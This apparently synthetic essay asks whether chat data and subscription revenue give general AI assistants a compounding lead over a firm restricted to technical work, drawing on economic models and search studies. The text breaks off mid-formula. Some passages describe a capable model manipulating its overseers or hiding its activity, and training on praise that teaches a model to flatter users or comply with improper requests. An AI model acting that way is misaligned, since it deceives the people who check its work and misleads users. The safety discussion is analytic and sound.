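# User data and usage revenue as feedback loops in AI, and their cost to a firm limited to technical work

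## The two feedback loops and the restriction they would penalise

A general assistant is an AI product that converses with the public on any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Unlike a laboratory without public users, the firms that run these assistants get money from their users and a record of what people asked and how they responded to the answers. Either may help a firm build its next model. In the data loop, often called a data flywheel, more users may provide more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. In the revenue loop, more usage may bring in more income, which buys more computing power for research and training, which improves the model and leads to more usage.

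Both loops matter for a proposal from the field of AI safety to build advanced AI only for science and engineering. A restricted firm is a developer that works this way, either by its own promise or under a rule. It offers no general assistant, so it has no chat logs or subscription revenue from the public. The restriction is a small disadvantage if the loops are weak, but if they are strong, the firm falls further behind its competitors every year it keeps the restriction, and the pressure to drop it grows.

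### How a model is made and where users come in

An assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network made of layers of connected numerical units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages, from collecting data to monitoring and updating the model after release.

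Developers first collect and clean data from across the internet. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of these examples, which gives it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a piece of text but is a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Part of this is further training on chosen examples from a particular field. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

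Where the score comes from matters a great deal to a firm without users. Developers can base it on people's opinions by asking them which of several answers they prefer, training a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and using it to score outputs in bulk. For tasks with right and wrong answers, like mathematics and programming, developers use verifiable rewards, which are checks that need no human opinion, such as a software test or a proof checker.

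After post-training, the developer builds the model into a product, with a chat window, web access and content filters, and releases it. ChatGPT, for example, is the system around the model GPT-5. The stages overlap and repeat, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists evaluation and improvement after release as part of the process. The developer can also use people's conversations with the product in the next round of training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps these for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. The change excluded business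 customers and anyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface other software uses to call the model. Under these terms, those customers bring Anthropic income but no training data, so the two loops do not always involve the same users.

Developers also have to work out what, if anything, a model should learn from a logged conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats each log as a triple (x, y, u), where x is the user's task with its context, y is the model's answer and u is the user's next message. If a programmer asks for a function and replies that it crashes on an empty list, u contains a correction that a developer could train on, but if the programmer types "thanks" or changes the subject, u may contain nothing usable. A single reply can also imply several changes, each right only for certain kinds of task.

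According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. User data feeds into post-training, but this shift does not necessarily favour firms with many users. The report credits the newer "reasoning" systems with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science, where a program can often check the answer without a user. The role of revenue is clearer, because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

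### Where the flywheel came from

A flywheel is a heavy wheel that takes many pushes to get moving and then keeps turning on its own momentum. The management writer Jim Collins made it a metaphor for companies. Jeff Bezos invited him to work with Amazon's executives in 2001, during the dot-com bust, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *‘Good to Great’ Author Jim Collins Shares How to Drive ‘Flywheel’ Momentum*. In *Turning the Flywheel*, Collins credits Amazon with taking the idea further by identifying the specific drivers of its own flywheel.

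Investors in machine-learning start-ups had a closely related idea, which they called data network effects. *The power of data network effects* gives the standard definition: a product becomes smarter as its users contribute data, so it serves them better and attracts more of them. Rampell, Pande and Chokshi (2016) warned in *Data Network Effects*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, that a huge body of data does not by itself make a network effect. CB Insights' *Data network effects* describes a case in which having users was not enough, because they also needed a reason to contribute. The company, which sells business data, spent four years asking outsiders to submit theirs. From 2010 to 2014, submissions supplied 5% of its data and its own extraction software supplied the other 95%. It had largely given up on its "data flywheel" when people began writing in unprompted because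 they now wanted to appear on the platform.

By the time the phrase reached chatbot makers, it covered two mechanisms. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* defines the data version as a loop in which adoption sends user data back to the algorithm, the product improves, and adoption grows. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that feedback loops with hundreds of millions of users were "even more important than the upfront training corpus". As evidence, he cited the progress of Meta's advertising and of Reels, its short-video feed. Sternlicht (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg explained how Meta will crush Google and Microsoft at AI*, pointed out that he had yet to explain how user activity would become training data.

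Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the revenue loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Computing power supports research, research leads to products, and products bring in income that pays for more computing power. She does not mention training on what users type. Six months later, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she wrote that adoption brings both revenue and real-world feedback. By feedback she means seeing where customers find value and where they run into friction, which helps to shape research. This is useful, but a firm could learn a fair amount of it from a few hundred engineers at client companies.

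### Building for science and engineering only

The case for the restriction comes from researchers who worry about AI systems that understand people too well. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit), set out the general argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean whatever a system has learned about human preferences, approval or thinking.

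Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models is that they make a system's work harder to check. Suppose designers ask a very capable system to plan the transit network of a new city. They test it on invented cities, and the plans look good. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, this is decent evidence that the plans are good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it may have produced plans that please the designers at the expense of the passengers, and the designers cannot easily tell, because the system has learned to satisfy their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past papers, whose rising marks become a steadily worse guide to what the student knows. They also worry about programming faults, because a faulty system that understands human psychology well is better placed to hide its activity or manipulate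 its overseers.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned this into a concrete plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to make sure that the model was not reasoning about anything outside those problems. Hubinger did not regard the plan as safe by construction, because a model that reasons only about those problems could still create other models that reason about more.

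Both works take up the question of whether such a system could compete. Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties:

- It is unclear how to put a system that knows nothing of people to good use. A superb theorem prover does not obviously lead to a better future.
- People find it hard to write down exactly what they want, and a system that can guess what they mean spares them the trouble.
- For some tasks, imitating human thinking may simply be the best method.
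- Even a puzzle carries traces of whoever set it, so the knowledge is hard to keep out altogether.

Hubinger divides competitiveness in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing its whole lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He thought STEM AI's training competitiveness would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with, say, language. He was torn about its performance competitiveness. Confinement to technical problems could "massively limit the applicability" of the system, yet work such as protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. He also saw a drawback unrelated to markets, which is that a system that must not think about people cannot help align later systems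 to human wishes.

Both discussions of competitiveness leave out customers, which is understandable given that Hubinger wrote in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. But in his test for training competitiveness, a team uses up its lead once, on a safer method. If rivals had a working data or revenue loop, the restricted firm would keep losing ground for as long as they had users.

Kumar and Garrabrant note that a system trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificial virtual world. A firm that pre-trains on the internet and then sells only engineering tools therefore still exposes its model to human data, even though the model has no chat users. It gives up the two loops but gets only part of the safety benefit claimed in the original argument. Giving up human text as well would put the firm at a further disadvantage,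 probably a large one, but that disadvantage would be unrelated to users.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The fear that a restricted firm must fall behind rests on five claims:

1. People who use a general assistant leave behind data that a developer can learn from and could not get as cheaply elsewhere.
2. Training on those data makes the model better.
3. Some of the improvement carries over to technical work. The share that does so is the *transfer*.
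4. Income from usage buys computing power that the firm could not otherwise have had.
5. The resulting lead compounds, because a better model brings in more users, data and income, and rivals cannot catch up by other means.

The data loop would put a restricted firm behind in technical work only if rivals collect more data from non-technical use and that data improves technical ability. If conversations about holidays and cover letters teach a model nothing about chemistry, a rival gains no advantage in chemistry by collecting more of them. The revenue loop does not require non-technical data to be useful for technical work, because chips bought with chat subscriptions can train a theorem prover as readily as a chatbot. It could therefore harm the restricted firm even if the data loop had no value for technical work.

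Transfer is the claim firms make most casually. Anthropic told users that their data would help future models with "coding, analysis, and reasoning", and OpenAI tells them that shared content improves its models' general capabilities. Neither company gave a measurement, and both were explaining why they wanted the data. Anthropic's request also covered both chats and coding sessions. Coding sessions are already technical work, so a gain in coding from the combined data would not show that ordinary conversation had contributed.

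The claim about income is less well supported than it looks. Friar reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She interprets this as computing power driving revenue, and says more computing power would have brought customers faster. The revenue loop also requires revenue to fund computing power, but OpenAI says it draws on private capital and commercial partnerships as well as sales. A restricted firm could in principle raise money from investors too.

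Saying that an advantage compounds is a stronger claim than saying it lasts, because a firm can hold a steady advantage for years without it growing. Economists have worked out conditions under which learning from customers produces a steady advantage or a growing one.

### Three gaps

A restricted firm could fall behind in three ways. Its models may be worse at science and engineering, they may be worse at dealing with people (conversation, persuasion, reading a mood), or the firm may earn less. Each can happen without the others, but people regularly cite evidence for one as though it settled another. Zuckerberg's example of Reels and advertising shows that user feedback improves a system for predicting what users will watch and click, which is little evidence about physics. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) applies the flywheel name to chat models that developers want to make more engaging, which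 is also a skill with people, and OpenAI's revenue figures measure income.

The gaps also differ in how much they matter. Being worse at handling people is close to the purpose of the restriction, since Kumar and Garrabrant wanted systems that knew less about human psychology. Lost income matters mainly because of what the money would have bought, and technical work can also earn money. Friar expects licensing and outcome-based pricing as AI moves into drug discovery and energy. The technical deficit is the one that would make the restriction hard to keep, because the firm would fall behind at the only work it is allowed to do.

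However, technical skill and skill with people are harder to separate than I have suggested. An engineer rarely provides a finished specification. She might describe a bracket that keeps cracking, leave out important details, and expect the system to ask about the load. A model that solves every well-posed problem could still fail her, and whether that counts as a technical failure or a failure in dealing with people depends on who writes the test.

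## When learning from customers gives a firm a lasting lead

A product that improves with use gives the firm with the most users a head start. Whether that lead lasts depends on how much each firm still has to learn and how much a rival will pay to catch up. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) includes both factors in a model where an incumbent and an entrant compete on price over repeated periods. The journal version (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) also covers privacy rules and firms that buy others for their data.

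### Selling below cost in order to learn

In the model, firm i's product is worth sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ) to a customer. The term sᵢ is the product's value before the firm has learned anything from customers, and Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the firm has made sales. The learning function fᵢ gives the value added by that experience. It never falls, and it stops rising once Nᵢ reaches a threshold. (Hagiu and Wright show that their results also hold without a threshold, as long as fᵢ grows no faster than some power of Nᵢ.) Both firms pay the same cost to serve a customer. All customers buy from whichever firm offers more value after subtracting the price, so only one firm sells and learns in each period.

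The last parameter is δ, a number between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 next period counts as δ today. A firm has a low δ if it is impatient or its investors demand high returns.

Once both firms have learned all they can, the better product wins every period, and its maker charges the difference in value on top of cost. If its product is worth 12 to customers and the rival's is worth 10, it earns 2 per period. Until then, a sale is worth more than the money it brings in, because the seller's product improves while the rival's does not. A firm will therefore sell below cost if it has to, losing at most the difference between its discounted future profits if it wins the sale and if it loses it.

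Hagiu and Wright solve the model by working backwards from the point when neither firm has anything left to learn. They compare the firms by the sum v₀ + δv₁ + δ²v₂ + …, where v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on are the values a firm would offer now and in each later period if it sold in all of them. The firm with the larger sum wins now and in every later period, since each sale improves its own product and leaves the rival's unchanged.

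Suppose an incumbent has finished learning and its product is worth 10 every period. An entrant's product is worth 0 in the first period, but after one period of serving customers it will be worth 12 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, the incumbent's total discounted value is 10/(1 − δ) and the entrant's is 12δ/(1 − δ), so the entrant wins when δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If a period is a year, this means the entrant wins if its investors will accept a return of 20% a year or less.

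To win customers today, the entrant has to sell at 10 below cost, because its product is worth nothing and the incumbent can offer them a value of 10 at cost. From the next period on, the entrant earns 2 per period. With δ = 0.9, those later profits are worth 18 today, so the entrant accepts the loss of 10. With δ = 0.8, they are worth only 8, so the incumbent keeps the customers. But since the entrant would sell at up to 8 below cost to win them, the incumbent can charge only 2 above cost, although its product is worth 10 more than the entrant's. An entrant that never sells anything can therefore still hold down the leader's profits, as long as it could learn from customers and has the money to fund that learning.

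A firm's competitive position therefore depends on more than how much data it has today. If two firms have the same learning curve and equally good starting products, the one with more past customers wins. But an entrant with less data can win if its learning curve is steeper or keeps rising for longer, for example because it has a better algorithm.

A new training technique that lets both firms learn from less data can favour either the incumbent or the entrant. Hagiu and Wright model learning as an S-shaped curve, in which a firm learns nothing until it has some minimum of data, then improves steadily, then stops. If neither firm has reached the rising part, bringing it closer helps the incumbent, which gets there first. If both are already on the rising part, bringing the ceiling closer helps the entrant, because the incumbent has fewer periods left to benefit from its lead.

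All of this depends on firms being able to change their prices. If both products have to be free, the entrant in the example can't cut its price to make up for its bad first period. Customers compare 10 with 0 and choose the incumbent every period, even when δ is 0.99. In a market of free products, a newcomer needs a good product before it has users, or another way to pay people to use it.

### Learning from everyone and learning from one customer

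So far Nᵢ has counted all of a firm's past customers. This fits what Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning, in which data pooled from all users improves the product for each of them. For example, Google Maps uses data from each driver's phone to help predict traffic for the others. Within-user learning improves the product for one person from that person's own history. A Nest thermostat learns when you like the heating on, but this doesn't improve your neighbour's thermostat.

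The condition for winning is the same in both cases, but the winner's profit is not. In the example with δ = 0.8, the incumbent wins. With across-user learning it earns 2 per period forever, which is worth 10 today. Customers ignore the 12 the entrant could offer later, because one person's choice has no effect on whether the entrant ever gets there. With within-user learning, a customer who picks the entrant today gets a product worth 12 from tomorrow on, whatever everyone else does. Customers who can see that a firm is about to lock them in also want payment for it up front. For such a customer the incumbent's whole stream is worth 50 and the entrant's is worth 48, so the incumbent can keep 2 in total.

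Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?*, a plain-language companion to the model, that within-user learning also does nothing to attract new customers. They think a firm is safest when it learns both within and across users. A person who has trained a product to their own habits is reluctant to leave it, so they have a reason to care which product everyone else will use and improve in future.

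Customers' expectations matter when a product improves both from all users' data and from each customer's own use. Suppose two free products start with no user data, the pooled data of all users will add 3 to a product's value, and one period of personal use will add 2. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the incumbent, a customer who starts with the entrant can either stay and miss the pooled improvement, or switch to the incumbent a period later and be behind on the personal one. They will take the smaller loss, so with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the entrant's product has to be better by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 before it is sure to win. This barrier disappears if either kind of learning is worth nothing. An AI assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations and also trains on everyone's has both kinds.

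### Leads that spread into other markets

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) is much more pessimistic about entrants. In its model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and information about users makes each further improvement cheaper. The firm with more users can therefore match any improvement the smaller firm makes at lower cost. The smaller firm expects this and stops investing, and the leader, no longer facing a competitive threat, stops too. The paper finds that the market tips to one firm for almost any initial difference in quality and then stays that way. Hiring away the leader's engineers would not help the smaller firm, because the leader would still have the data.

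They then consider markets where data from one is useful in another, which they call connected markets. The idea is similar to transfer in machine learning. A firm that dominates one market can use its data to improve products more cheaply in a second, even if traditional companies have served that market for years, and then move on to a third. They suggest this helps explain why Google's parent company, Alphabet, moved from search into cars, health care and finance.

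The two models give different results for two reasons. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant can win customers with low prices, but in Prüfer and Schottmüller's it cannot, because firms compete through investment in quality. Prüfer and Schottmüller also assume that quality can always rise, so the leader never runs out of improvements it can make more cheaply than its rival. They note that if quality had an upper limit, the smaller firm would tend to catch up once the leader got close to it, as in older models of firms that learn to produce at lower cost. Such a limit is easier to picture for a thermostat than for a system meant to do research.

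The claim about connected markets also holds only if data from one market are useful in the other, and they can fail to be even when the two markets look alike. The start-up x.ai, which Hagiu and Wright describe in their companion article, made a software agent that arranged meetings by email. Google, with its mail and calendar services, looked like a formidable competitor. x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, disagreed, because none of Google's emails recorded how a person replies to a software agent proposing a time. Google would have had to launch its own agent to collect those replies.

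Several of Hagiu and Wright's other examples concern how soon additional data stop being useful and how easily a rival can get data elsewhere. Makers of smart thermostats face plenty of competition, partly because a thermostat learns a household's habits quickly. Companies that filter spam can buy data cheaply. A driver-assistance system, by contrast, may need a moderate amount of data to be right 90% of the time and vastly more to reach 99.99%, and almost all of its economic value comes from that last improvement. Web search has a similar problem with unusual queries, which researchers have measured.

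### What query data do for a search engine

A search engine records which results people click. If most people who type a certain query skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third one up. Researchers often judge the quality of results by the click-through rate, which in most of these studies is how often people click on the top result.

Studies of ordinary search traffic find that results improve as an engine sees a query more often, at a declining rate. A 2017 study by He and colleagues found this in the logs of two large search engines, covering several hundred billion searches. Schäfer and Sapi, in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that going from 1 search for a query to 5,000 on Yahoo raised the click-through rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, and that the engine learned faster when it also had personal information about the people searching.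 But it is hard to tell from logs alone what the data contributed, because some common queries, such as "facebook", would be easy to answer even if only ten people typed them.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, avoided the problem by running an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine that promised its users privacy. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries through the same algorithm with different amounts of its click data, from all of it down to 0.1%. People then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine any of them came from.

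For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and raters then thought they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, the results were much worse and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. The rarest three quarters of queries each came up about once a week. Together with the next rarest group, they made up 74% of all searches, so a search engine has to handle them well to be good.

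Klein and colleagues consider their estimates cautious, partly because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, and retraining would have made the results even worse. But they simulated losing half the data by halving the number of clicks on each result and rounding down, so any result with a single click lost it. If Cliqz had lost a random half of its data, about half of those single clicks would have remained. The rounding matters most for rare queries, so the curve for those is probably somewhat too steep.

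*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, by Lei, Chen and Sen, describes an experiment in China with a smaller search engine that supplemented its own data with data from the market leader. Klein and colleagues report that when the engine lost access to the leader's data, the click-through rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%, which is a noticeable but survivable loss.

The best evidence on firms that are already large comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). They used Microsoft's internal Bing logs to follow new queries from their first appearance. To separate the effect of data from other changes over time, they looked only at the part of the click-through rate that depended on which result was on top. They found that each doubling of the number of searches adds about the same amount to the click-through rate. They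 estimate that Bing's rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. Google has roughly eight times Bing's share of desktop search in the United States, so about three doublings of data would add 1.3 percentage points. The estimate rests on strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

Their result is more consistent with the Cliqz experiment than it seems. If each doubling of data brings the same gain, a tiny search engine can double its data with few extra searches, and it gains a lot from another engine's data. An engine the size of Bing has already made most of those gains, and its next doubling takes as many searches as it has ever handled. On this evidence, user data protect large search engines from small ones much better than they protect the largest from the second largest.

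Allcott and colleagues studied why Google has around 90% of the search market. They recruited 2,354 people, recorded their searches through a browser extension, and tried to get some of them to change search engine. When they required Google users to actively choose a search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. When they offered people $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept using it after the payments stopped, mostly because they found it better than they had expected. For another group, they made Bing's results worse by reversing their order. People rated the results lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

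That breaks the loop at a step theorists don't usually examine, since both models assume that customers go to the better product. In Allcott and colleagues' data, extra searches improve the results a little, and better results win over few people, so the feedback amplifies other changes in market share by only about 1%. Most Google users have never tried Bing and don't know how good it is. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and one has done litigation consulting for Google.

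### The Google case and the order to share data

A US court had to decide how much user data matter while much of this research was under way. The Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The case centered on contracts that made Google the default search engine on browsers and phones, for which it was paying about $26 billion a year. Mehta treated user data as important at almost every stage of running a search engine, from choosing which pages to collect to ranking them. He found that the contracts had kept rivals from getting the volume of searches they needed to compete. He also cited internal Google experiments suggesting that the company could make its results considerably worse without losing much revenue.

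In his September 2025 remedy decision, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, Chrome and its Gemini assistant. He also ordered Google to share part of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, though not its advertising data, with qualifying competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing during the appeal. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act, which the EU has enforced since March 2024, already gives other search engines the right to request search data from the dominant firm.

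Economists disagree about what sharing data will achieve. Klein and colleagues consider it necessary for competition but probably not sufficient. When Allcott and colleagues simulated Bing getting all of Google's data, Google's share stayed at 88.9%, and it hardly moved even under the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed. The order also covers other firms, and the Cliqz results suggest that a small search engine would benefit far more than Bing.

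Hagiu and Wright add that an entrant that expects to get the leader's data soon has less reason to win customers now with low prices. Suppose the entrant in the earlier example, with δ = 0.8, knew that shared data would bring its product up to 12 next period whether it sold anything or not. It would stop offering customers a discount of 8, and the incumbent could charge 10 above cost rather than 2 in the meantime. Customers gain once the entrant has the data, but whether they gain overall depends on how far behind the entrant was and how good its product is without the data. Prüfer and Schottmüller expect more benefit from sharing, because in their model it gives both firms the same costs and removes the reason for the market to tip.

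### How general assistants differ from search

A search engine can learn from clicks almost by counting. If forty people searched for the same thing and thirty clicked on the same page, the engine can predict fairly well what to show the forty-first. People write to an assistant in their own words, often at length, and include details that nobody else will, so nearly every request is a rare query. Cliqz was still improving on rare queries, but it did so by adding up clicks on the same or similar queries, and an assistant has much less to add up. An assistant gains only if training on one person's conversation makes it better at answering a different question from someone else, and the feedback in a conversation is harder to interpret than a click.

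A new assistant also has much better alternatives to user data than a new search engine does. A new search engine has little except the text of the pages to help it with a query it has never seen. Pre-training on internet text gives a new assistant a high sᵢ, in Hagiu and Wright's terms, before its first user arrives. Substitutes like this keep spam filtering competitive, and pre-training limits how much of an assistant's value can come from fᵢ.

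Imitation is easier too. Hagiu and Wright argue that a data lead is weak when competitors can see the resulting improvements and copy them. A customer of a leading assistant can collect its answers and train another model on them. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) mentions Alpaca, an early open model trained this way. Such copying gives a firm with no users some of what the leader learned from its own. Firms can forbid it in their terms of service, but customers can still collect the answers they receive.

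Speed probably matters as well. A search engine can use this morning's clicks to rank this afternoon's results, but an assistant's users usually see no improvement until the developer finishes another round of post-training. In the model, this delay makes each period longer and δ smaller, so a firm gains less by losing money on today's users to learn from them. On the other hand, assistant developers charge for subscriptions and usage, so they can offer discounts, which free search can't, and investors have been willing to fund those discounts.

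The market for assistants may also end up with few suppliers for a reason unrelated to learning from customers. Vipra and Korinek trace the tendency towards concentration at the frontier mainly to the cost of training a model. That cost is very high and doesn't depend on the number of users, while serving each extra user costs little. A firm with a hundred million users can therefore spread its training costs further than a firm with one million, even if it discards every conversation. In 2023 they also expected strong competition among models just behind the frontier. If a few firms come to dominate general assistants, we won't be able to tell from that alone whether user data put them there.

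Evidence from search is least useful for judging how much AI assistants can improve. Cliqz was about as good as Google for common queries, and the answer to "weather Munich" probably can't get much better. Assistants still have a lot of room to improve at tasks such as finding a fault in a large program or designing an experiment, which is closer to Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, where quality can rise without limit. Their users may also be less forgiving than people who search the web. Few of Allcott and colleagues' participants left Bing when its results came in the wrong order, but a programmer whose code won't run finds out within minutes.

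## How conversations are turned into training data

When an AI assistant gives a programmer code that won't run, the firm that runs the assistant learns of the failure only if she reacts in a way its logs record. It may train on her reaction only if its terms allow that. Her conversation then has to pass several rounds of selection before it changes the model's weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts.

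### Logging and consent

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, lists what Meta collects under a policy change of December 2025: people's prompts, the answers they received, the actions they requested and the feedback they gave. At Anthropic the training data can include a whole conversation and whatever the user pasted into it, but not files that Claude reads through a connection to a service such as Google Drive, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

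Firms generally treat consumers as having agreed to training on their conversations unless they object. *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as firms whose default settings allow such training. The ways to object and the exceptions differ by firm.

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, opting out of training applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI does not train on chats in the separate Temporary Chat mode. Even after a user opts out, if they rate an answer thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

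*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 change of terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the firm now trains on chats unless users disable the setting. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Incognito chats are exempt, but conversations flagged for a safety review are not, and Anthropic may use those to train the models that enforce its usage policy. At Anthropic too, a thumbs rating sends in the whole conversation, though the firm does not combine it with the same person's other chats.

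According to the copy of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platform terms, Google trains on saved chats, files and screens when a setting called Keep Activity is on, with help from human reviewers. When it is off, Google doesn't train on new chats unless the user sends feedback. In the March 2025 version of the notice, the setting was on by default for adults. In the May 2026 version, Google adds that the activity settings do not control its processing of chats into anonymised data for improving its services, so turning Keep Activity off does not stop that processing.

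Meta gives users the least control of the four. According to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out of training as of November 2024, though anyone could keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes a right to object that covers public data, such as posts and comments. Meta also planned to train on people's questions to its assistant. In March 2026 it clarified that this includes messages people choose to share with its AI features.

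Business customers' conversations are usually excluded from training by default. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude them, and OpenAI's exclusion covers its Enterprise, Business, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers products and its API, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Customers of either firm can opt in, and at Anthropic sending feedback or a bug report also counts as permission. When a shop uses Meta's AI to answer customers, however, Meta may use those messages to improve the AI.

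A restricted firm that sold to laboratories and engineering companies would probably also have to exempt their data from training and would collect little from them, but its unrestricted rivals collect little from such customers too. The main gap in the exemption is individual subscriptions, which include coding tools at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Choosing what to learn from

A firm first removes data it shouldn't keep. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training sets. The firms' terms don't describe how they choose from the remaining data, but academic work on public logs gives an idea of what the choice involves.

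Most of that work uses two collections. WildChat has over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. WildChat is closer to everyday use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes that Arena visitors come to test models, so their conversations are shorter and include more odd or badly defined tasks.

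Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, dropped requests related to the image generator Midjourney and kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model decide whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should have been vegan, the complaint is useful for that person, but a model that learned from it would start giving vegan recipes to everyone. The language model accepted only 47.9% of the feedback, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The rest of the feedback is useful at best for adapting a model to the user who gave it.

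### What a reaction can mean

Users rarely rate or praise responses. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click thumbs up or down, and asking more often can annoy people. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat and found that 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Another 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. In 26.5%, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and in 4.8% they repeated the request without adding anything.

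Most of the usable signal is in users' retries. These become more common as a conversation goes on, and after the fifth turn they make up 83% of what users write. By then the assistant has usually failed several times, and quick successes provide almost no signal.

The counts are rough. When Liu and colleagues had the smaller GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of it, although the researchers themselves agreed fairly well on what counted. And finding a reaction is easier than interpreting it:

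| What the user does | What it may show | What else it may show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks thumbs up or down | The answer was right or wrong | She liked or disliked its tone |
| Writes "thanks, great" | The answer worked | She is being polite about a failure |
| Corrects the answer | Where it went wrong | A wish she hadn't mentioned before |
| Rephrases or repeats the request | The answer missed the point | Her first wording was unclear |
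| Regenerates the answer | She was dissatisfied | She wanted several versions to choose from |
| Changes the subject or leaves | She got what she needed | She gave up |

Even praise is an unreliable sign of quality. Liu and colleagues found that in both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read these requests, they saw that people tend to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. A developer who rewards every praised answer would teach the model to comply with such requests. Training on ratings can also teach a model to flatter users, a problem OpenAI had with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

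Chang and colleagues studied feedback that users give without trying. They paid 59 crowd workers to question pairs of models about Wikipedia topics while a website tracked their mouse and, through a webcam, their eyes. Reward models given only the text predicted which answer a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. Most of the improvement came from the mouse, which people have to move to scroll through a long answer. A firm with many users could collect a great deal of this mouse data, but the experiment shows that a firm with no users can hire people to produce it.

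### From a reaction to a weight update

Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets a page and a half, and writes "shorter, please". The developer can have a model rewrite the answer with that complaint in view, which gives a pair of answers to the same request x. The rewrite is the preferred one and the original is the rejected one. A reward model r gives each answer a score, and the developer trains it to reduce the loss

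−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

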